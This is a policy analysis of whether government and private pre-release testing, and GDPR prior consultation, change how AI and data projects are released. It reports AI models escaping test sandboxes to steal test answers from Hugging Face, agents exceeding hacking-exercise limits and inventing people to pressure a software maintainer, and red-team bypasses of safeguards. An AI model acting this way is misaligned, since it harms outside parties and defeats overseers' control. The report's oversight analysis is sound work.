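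The change makes some sense, because testers who find a dangerous capability need someone senior to listen. But Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had written to him and Kratsios about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If one office can influence what the American testers publish and whether the British testers get a model in time, the two institutes are less of an independent check on each other than they appear.

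Another difficulty is that the centre's official goals include promoting American AI. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed in March included secure deployment, supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and shaping international conditions to favour American AI. A centre that wants American products to succeed has a reason to find their faults before a foreign adversary does, but it has less reason to draw attention to a fault that would put customers off.

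In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to remake the centre as Lutnick did in 2025. Unless the law also gave the centre a right to examine models, its staff would still need the developers' permission.

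## Has government testing changed the AI models that companies release?

Government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed, and OpenAI has published the most detailed examples. Most of the fixes changed the safeguards around a model rather than what the model can do, and OpenAI had good reasons of its own to make them. There is much less evidence that testing has led to expensive changes. The US government disrupted two major releases in the summer of 2026, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither disruption happened because its testers had found a fault.

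### The ChatGPT Agent repair

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. The US centre got early access, learned how the product worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

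The testers thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They kept testing and found an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the problem within one business day.

The case reflects well on the centre, because less persistent testers would have stopped at their first conclusion. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since the centre seems to have found the flaws in a product people were already using. Fixing them also didn't conflict with OpenAI's interests, because it would have lost customers if strangers could impersonate them, and a one-day repair presumably cost little.

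### Safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and began before release. From May 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards that are meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping someone make a biological weapon. They looked for universal attacks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. Over four rounds of testing and repair, they found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

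OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the company had patched all seven. OpenAI still planned to give the testers the updated system for another attempt, so outsiders had not yet fully checked the repairs when the card came out.

The collaboration continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing parts of the product, changing how it enforced its usage policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. One set of faults had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

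According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but the attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

The testers also had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, so some of the flaws they found would have been hard to discover from outside. This makes the number of reports a little less alarming, and it also suggests that the government found flaws ordinary researchers would have missed.

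Almost all of this detail comes from OpenAI. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorses the company's account but adds no figures of its own. Even less is public about Anthropic. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the company's September 2025 disclosure that government researchers examined its systems at several stages of development, tried to get past early safeguards, and produced findings that informed changes to its defences. "Informed" could describe anything from a redesign to a small adjustment.

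UK AISI summarised two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. The government claimed in the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gave no example of such a decision.

One way to measure progress is to record how long experts need to break each new model's safeguards. But even a large increase would not show how much government testers contributed, because developers also work to improve the safeguards. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards.

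### Would OpenAI have made the repairs anyway?

OpenAI would have improved its biological safeguards even without UK AISI. It also hired 16 testers with relevant PhDs, who made 179 submissions. Sixteen submissions exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a private research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial weaknesses.

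Still, UK AISI found the seven universal attacks, and OpenAI fixed those particular vulnerabilities. Someone else might have found a few of them eventually, perhaps after release. The testing probably made the product somewhat safer.

These repairs tell us little about how OpenAI would treat advice it disliked. Nobody at the company wanted ChatGPT Agent to help a terrorist, and none of the published fixes is known to have delayed a launch or removed a feature that customers wanted. OpenAI also chose which examples to publish. It wrote that "some" of UK AISI's reports led to each kind of repair, but didn't say how many led to no change. Developers have little reason to publicize advice they rejected, so how often they follow government advice is unknown.

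### Delayed and restricted releases in 2026

No public case shows that a finding by either institute made a developer cancel a release, or delay or narrow one against its wishes. Several releases in 2026 were close enough to be worth examining.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, so that companies running critical infrastructure could find and patch their own weaknesses. UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability and reported "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The result supported Anthropic's caution, but there is no sign that it caused the restriction.

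Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

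Anthropic disputed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The company tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier anyway. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that on 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, a narrower group than before. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days.

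This was an expensive change that the developer didn't want, but it began with another company's finding and a legal order. The US centre's part was to test the old and new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this about the original safeguards, their opinion either came too late to prevent the shutdown or wasn't influential enough to do so.

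OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest example of government testing holding back a release. In late June the White House asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" but went along with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, in the words of Axios' source, which sounds much more like licensing than advice.

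The limited preview began on 26 June. Axios reported that the government cleared the model after more testing by the US centre and meetings with officials, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not specify the changes, but if they included expensive ones that OpenAI had resisted, this would be the best evidence so far that government testing can alter a release.

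But the White House asked for the restriction before the centre did its additional testing. Officials had already seen a preview of the model's abilities, and Axios' source said they intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. They wanted time to examine a powerful model, rather than acting on a fault that testers had found. The request also came less than two weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and had been working with the administration since before that order, but its executives had just seen what the government could do to a company that did not have its approval.

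UK AISI had no such threat behind it when it tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before release. It ran the model, with the cyber classifiers switched off, through simulated hacking exercises that could not reach real targets. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that, in these simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise's scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, or the earlier GPT-5.5.

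OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because UK AISI examined one kind of misconduct and OpenAI summarised many tests. Either way, the institute's finding did not stop the release. OpenAI did take Astra's hacking ability seriously. Its own investigation rated the model "critical" under the company's safety framework, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. The company can evidently accept burdensome precautions, but in this case it set the threshold and decided that the model had crossed it.

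### Harms that the tests missed

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that UK AISI's pre-release analysis "did not prevent" Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that some of those instances were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief.

Grok is weak evidence that the institute's tests are bad, because neither speaker established that UK AISI had tested Grok's image tool. When Narayan gave evidence to Parliament in July, he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not xAI, as the developers whose recent models the institute had received before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

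Government scientists also aren't needed to discover that an image generator makes sexualised pictures. The company decides whether to block the pictures, and an adviser cannot force it to. Dodds's criticism is therefore stronger against the government than against the testers. When another MP asked how ministers were ensuring that AI was developed responsibly, Narayan mentioned the institute first.

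The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap in government testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that the US centre examined before its public launch. Another was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

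Government testers may never see a prototype that won't be sold, and the safeguards they help improve offer no protection if the developer has switched them off. Testing still had some value in this case, because UK AISI had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. But that finding was not enough to predict when a model would use this ability against a real company.

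The break-in at another company persuaded OpenAI to impose strict controls on its research systems, and it accepted that they would slow its work. The repair to ChatGPT Agent, by comparison, took one day. There is no public example of a government tester's advice persuading OpenAI to accept a comparable slowdown.

Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before expanding its own staff's use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers pre-release testing necessary, but argues that gradual release and continuous monitoring should matter more. Government testers who get a model for a few weeks are better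 placed than staff with a 24-hour deadline, but they can't see what happens once thousands of people give it long and unusual tasks.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### UK AISI's own incident

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities carries risks. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The data came from the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had reached real people and organisations. The institute had been running the exercise on seven models since 25 July, and agents exceeded the exercise's limits in ten of 122 runs.

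| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 broke the intended limits in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are rough, because one Mythos 5 agent was responsible for much of the activity. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

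The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm from them. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being careful.

UK AISI accepted much of the blame. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the exercise live. Nobody had told the agents what internet use was allowed, and faulty instructions in some runs led them to treat the task as unsolvable without going outside it. The institute now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is adding live monitoring.

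Private testers have made comparable mistakes. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, accidentally connected an exercise that was meant to be isolated to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models then broke into a real website whose address happened to match that of its fictional target. Anthropic traced four incidents to a similar error by one of its evaluation partners. The danger therefore comes from testing powerful agents in badly controlled conditions, whether a government or a company runs the test. Making such tests compulsory would probably increase the number that need careful controls.

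The incident did produce useful knowledge. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

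UK AISI may have had some influence on Mythos 5.1, but there is not enough evidence to credit it with the model's improvement over Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. UK AISI published its report only four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, and Anthropic was investigating incidents of its own.

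The effect on testing itself is clearer. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Stricter conditions are sensible after what happened. But if developers become much more reluctant to switch off protections or share private material, testers will probably find fewer flaws as well as causing fewer accidents.

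## Does voluntary testing make AI developers disclose more to the public?

Voluntary testing has made AI developers tell governments more. Whether the public also learns more depends largely on what the testers publish. By late 2026, UK AISI still published findings that developers might have preferred to keep quiet, but the US centre had stopped doing so. Some of the most useful public criticism of a developer came from METR, a private evaluator with no legal powers.

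### Telling the government and telling the public

A developer will usually show testers more if it trusts them to keep the information confidential. OpenAI let UK AISI read the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and probably would not have if the institute had planned to publish it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that American developers gave the Office of the National Cyber Director confidential lists of their customers, which officials used to decide which "trusted partners" could use powerful models early. The developers would not have shared these lists if they had expected rivals to read them.

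The same confidentiality keeps everyone else from learning what the testers found, but without it there might have been no test. If testers find ten faults and publish two, the public still knows about two more than before. The public learns less when private reporting replaces reports that used to be public, or when a developer explains less about its own tests because the government has already seen them.

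When testers publish, developers may disclose more too. UK AISI published its report on the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own long investigation, which covered all nine runs in which the model overstepped. Anthropic might well have kept that analysis internal if UK AISI had said nothing. But the case may not be typical, because UK AISI was also disclosing its own mistake, and an incident involving outsiders would have been hard to hide.

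### Why silence should look bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that firms will disclose bad news without any law requiring it. The argument assumes that a seller knows how good its product is, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but cannot lie. Sellers of the best products disclose their quality, which makes buyers think less of everyone who stayed silent, so sellers of the next best products disclose too.

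Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers assume that an undisclosed score equals the average of all the undisclosed scores.

| Scores of the silent developers | What customers assume | Who then publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The developers with 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The developer with 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | The developer with 40 |
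| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

In the end, only the worst developer stays silent, and customers know it is silent because it is the worst. If AI testing worked this way, governments could let developers choose what to publish and the public would still be informed.

The argument depends on customers knowing that a silent developer has a result to hide. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that bad results can stay hidden when customers don't know this. If we add five developers whose models would get the same five scores but haven't been tested, they stay silent because they have nothing to publish. The tested developers with 60, 80 and 100 still publish, but those with 20 and 40 can now stay silent because customers can't tell them from the untested ones. The seven silent models have an average score of about 51, so customers rate a model that scored 20 at about two and a half times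 its actual score.

Pre-deployment testing looks much more like Dye's version. Customers can't tell from NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations whether a particular model was tested. When a developer announces a test, outsiders may not know which version the testers had or what they looked for. A developer whose model did well on biology and badly on hacking can publish only the biology result, and nobody outside will know that a hacking result exists.

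Two other assumptions are doubtful. Disclosure usually carries risks, since a detailed report may help competitors or attackers. Customers may also fail to recognise a bad test result, because real results have no common scale.

Testers could restore some of the pressure on developers to disclose without publishing any results. If they listed each model they had examined and the dangers they had tested it for, a system card that left out one of those dangers would look suspicious. An attacker would learn very little from such a list.

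### What the published reports contain

OpenAI names its government tester in its system cards. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 includes two sections on UK AISI's work, which take up roughly three of the first 71 pages. One covers alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and the other covers monitorability (whether people can tell what the model is doing from its written reasoning). UK AISI published under its own name its finding that Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations, so outsiders did not have to rely on OpenAI to learn about it.

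Customers who decided at launch whether to adopt the next release depended largely on the developer for information about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Two outside testers published their own accounts about two weeks later.

The first was UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models still found a way in. UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards and said that the results did not describe the public product. The finding is alarming, and the institute published it without giving criminals instructions for an attack.

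SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological dangers, released its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) a day later. SecureBio got access on 26 October. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. It sent preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the fix strengthened a backup protection.

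SecureBio's report is a good model for government testers. It shows which versions SecureBio tested, when it had access to them, what was wrong with them and what OpenAI did about it. Few other public accounts connect a dated finding to a dated change so clearly.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included the METR summary that Anthropic could edit, so readers got METR's conclusions in wording that both organizations had accepted. The card did not include a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 by UK AISI because the institute didn't get the model in time. A developer that restricts a tester's access also has fewer test results to disclose.

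*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said in July it had given the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Customers cannot learn from that statement alone what officials found. Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a wider assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part, although it signed a testing agreement with the US centre in May.

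### How American testing went private

The US centre used to publish evaluations of AI models. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the public could read a government assessment of two leading American models. Under President Biden, leading developers also agreed to follow the government's guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News.

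In June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into practice. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which rests on unnamed sources. Officials were worried at the time that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but members of the administration were also fighting over who should review models. The centre was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

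A pause for that reason should have ended once the new system was ready. The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework for voluntary testing, but would not describe its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The June order classified the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

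The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that uninvited companies had to guess what the framework contained. It was also unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

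Congress began asking that month why the centre's reports had stopped, but they had not resumed by November.

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review. The group is not against testing. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wants frontier models rigorously tested but objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

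The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and provided only an index:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
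- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers about trusted partners. The earliest is from 25 June, a day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

The public learned how long the rules are but not what they require. By early November, no court appeared to have ruled on whether the government could withhold the rules.

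### The case for secrecy

The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is believable for some of the records. Foreign hackers would learn from a list of trusted partners which companies hold an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The classified tests are also worth protecting, since a developer that knew them in advance could train its model to stay just below the threshold. Confidential commercial information has its own exemption under the Act, and developers would probably share less without it.

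Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. Axios expected it to set out rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and at least some of those could be published without showing anyone how to attack infrastructure such as power stations. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official had defended keeping the framework private even if it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may mention the secret threshold. But the government made the strong claim that it could not reasonably separate out and release any part of the 60 pages, even though companies are free to ignore the procedure.

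A complete halt to the American reports also looks excessive given UK AISI's record. The institute tests many of the same models for many of the same dangers, and it has told the public, without revealing the method, that a model can break into a well-defended network. The US centre could presumably do the same, perhaps after a delay.

### A private reviewer that disagrees in public

METR is a nonprofit rather than a public body, but like UK AISI it cannot demand access or punish anyone. In October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of the company's assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions.

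Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's assessment as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds because the models keep becoming more capable.

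The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have got too favourable an impression and had no way of knowing it. METR could correct this without revealing the examples.

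The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may still soften criticism in advance, although the phrase "far from adequate" suggests that METR didn't.

The terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, the report adds, but it kept the right to redact confidential information.

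Anthropic used that right heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure had no such drawback. The concern is reasonable for a company that thinks the race is already too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

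METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. Customers in Dye's version lack that information. But the missing evidence isn't necessarily bad news, because METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations.

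One disclosed detail shows what a public summary can omit. In August, Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have understood "about two" differently.

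In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had disagreed in public before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, it did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported the company's conclusion. Reviewing a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic kept inviting METR back, and on better terms, which is one sign that a firm wants more than cover.

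In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that it is, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Despite these ties, METR criticised Anthropic in reviews it published over the next two months. That partly answers Gyges, but not the point about revocation. Voluntary review also reveals nothing about a developer that never invites a reviewer.

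Anthropic deserves some credit for what it disclosed itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several embarrassing admissions from the August report, including that some agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and that Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic may have been more frank because it knew METR would read the internal version, though it may have wanted to be frank anyway.

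Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that even a trustworthy reviewer is a poor substitute for public evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends partly on judgement, and nobody can base safety standards on judgements they can't inspect. For example, other researchers can read what METR concluded in its November assessment and see how much is missing, but they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

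## Does prior consultation under data protection law change risky projects?

METR and the AI institutes see only what a developer agrees to show them. European data protection law, by contrast, requires firms to consult a regulator about their riskiest plans. But firms seem to use this formal procedure rarely, and most known changes to AI projects have come from informal talks with Ireland's regulator.

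### How Article 36 works

Prior consultation under Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation starts with an impact assessment, in which the firm describes what it wants to do with personal data, rates the risks to people, adds safeguards and judges how much risk is left. The article awkwardly refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could cover almost any project that started out risky. In practice the duty is narrower. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) reports that Poland's authority expects a firm to consult if the firm itself believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost.

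Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the firm then sends the regulator the impact assessment, the purposes and methods of the project, the safeguards, and details of who is responsible for what. The regulator can ask for anything else it needs, and the time it spends waiting doesn't count towards its limit of eight weeks, or fourteen for a complicated case. It must tell the firm within a month if it wants the longer period.

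The regulator need not reply to a firm whose plan it accepts. But the lack of a reply does not count as approval, and under an explanatory passage in the regulation, the regulator can still step in later. It can ban the work or take milder steps, such as issuing a formal warning or ordering changes. The ordinary procedure does not license projects, but for some work in the public interest, such as social protection and public health, a country may require firms to get the regulator's permission first.

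Bans seem to be uncommon, at least in the one country with usable figures. Cyprus's data protection authority reported 89 warnings about planned uses of data and no bans between 2018 and 2023, in answers published by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. The warnings rose from seven in 2018 to 32 in 2023. Some may have been unrelated to Article 36, and the figures do not show whether the firms changed their plans.

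### The firm judges its own risk

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to use face recognition to spot known shoplifters. It assesses the risk as high, because the cameras would scan every customer. The chain plans to put up signs, delete the faces that don't match and have a guard confirm each match. If it then records the remaining risk as moderate, it doesn't have to consult the regulator, which may never see the file. If a rival with the same cameras and safeguards recorded the remaining risk as high, it would have to hand over its plans, wait up to fourteen weeks and risk a ban.

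So prior consultation most burdens the firms that admit the limits of their safeguards. AI developers have similar discretion when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold they set themselves.

Fines could offset this. A firm that fails to consult when required can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) after a school tested face recognition on 22 pupils to record attendance. The breaches included an inadequate impact assessment and the failure to consult. A regulator can therefore reject an optimistic assessment and find that an organisation should have consulted it first.

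But the Swedish regulator learned about the trial from the press, after it had begun. It also found that the school had no lawful basis for using the pupils' biometric data, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for failing to consult. To punish that failure alone, a regulator would have to obtain the assessment and show that the firm had underrated the remaining risk. With evidence that strong, it could often bring a more serious charge about the project itself. Fines therefore give firms a reason not to write an absurd assessment, but probably do little to stop them from somewhat understating the risk.

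A British bill that lapsed before the 2024 election would have made prior consultation voluntary, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which revived much of that bill, left this change out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation, including common EU lists of the activities that need an impact assessment. Common lists would give firms less room to avoid writing an assessment, but firms would still decide how much risk remained at the end of it.

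### How often firms consult

There are few official statistics on prior consultation. The European Data Protection Board's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023) reproduces the European Commission's 2023 questionnaire for national regulators, which covered complaints, investigations and fines but had no question about consultations. Slovakia's authority replied that it did not even keep statistics on its corrective measures.

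Osiej and Czarnecki, who write for a Polish data protection website, asked the regulators directly. Their figures are totals for the period from May 2018, when the law took effect, to about October 2020, so they don't show whether consultation became more common from year to year.

| Country | Requests for consultation | Requests per million people (approximate) | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
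| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | 0 | 9 |

These add up to 176 requests. By comparison, a group of Irish supermarket and convenience store companies completed 215 impact assessments in three years, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most assessments shouldn't lead to a consultation, because firms can usually reduce the risk themselves. But nobody can work out how many firms avoided the duty, because there is no figure for how many assessments ended, or should have ended, with a high remaining risk.

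A low number of consultations could mean that the requirement is working. A firm that wants to avoid a fourteen-week wait might redesign its project until the risk is acceptable, but it might also leave the project unchanged and record a lower risk rating. Neither case would appear in the consultation statistics.

The differences between countries are more informative. Finland had more than a thousand times as many consultation requests per person as Germany, a gap too large to be explained by German firms making their projects safer. Some of the gap may come from how the regulators count, since Germany has a separate authority in each state. But much of it must reflect whether firms are used to approaching their regulator and what they expect to happen if they do.

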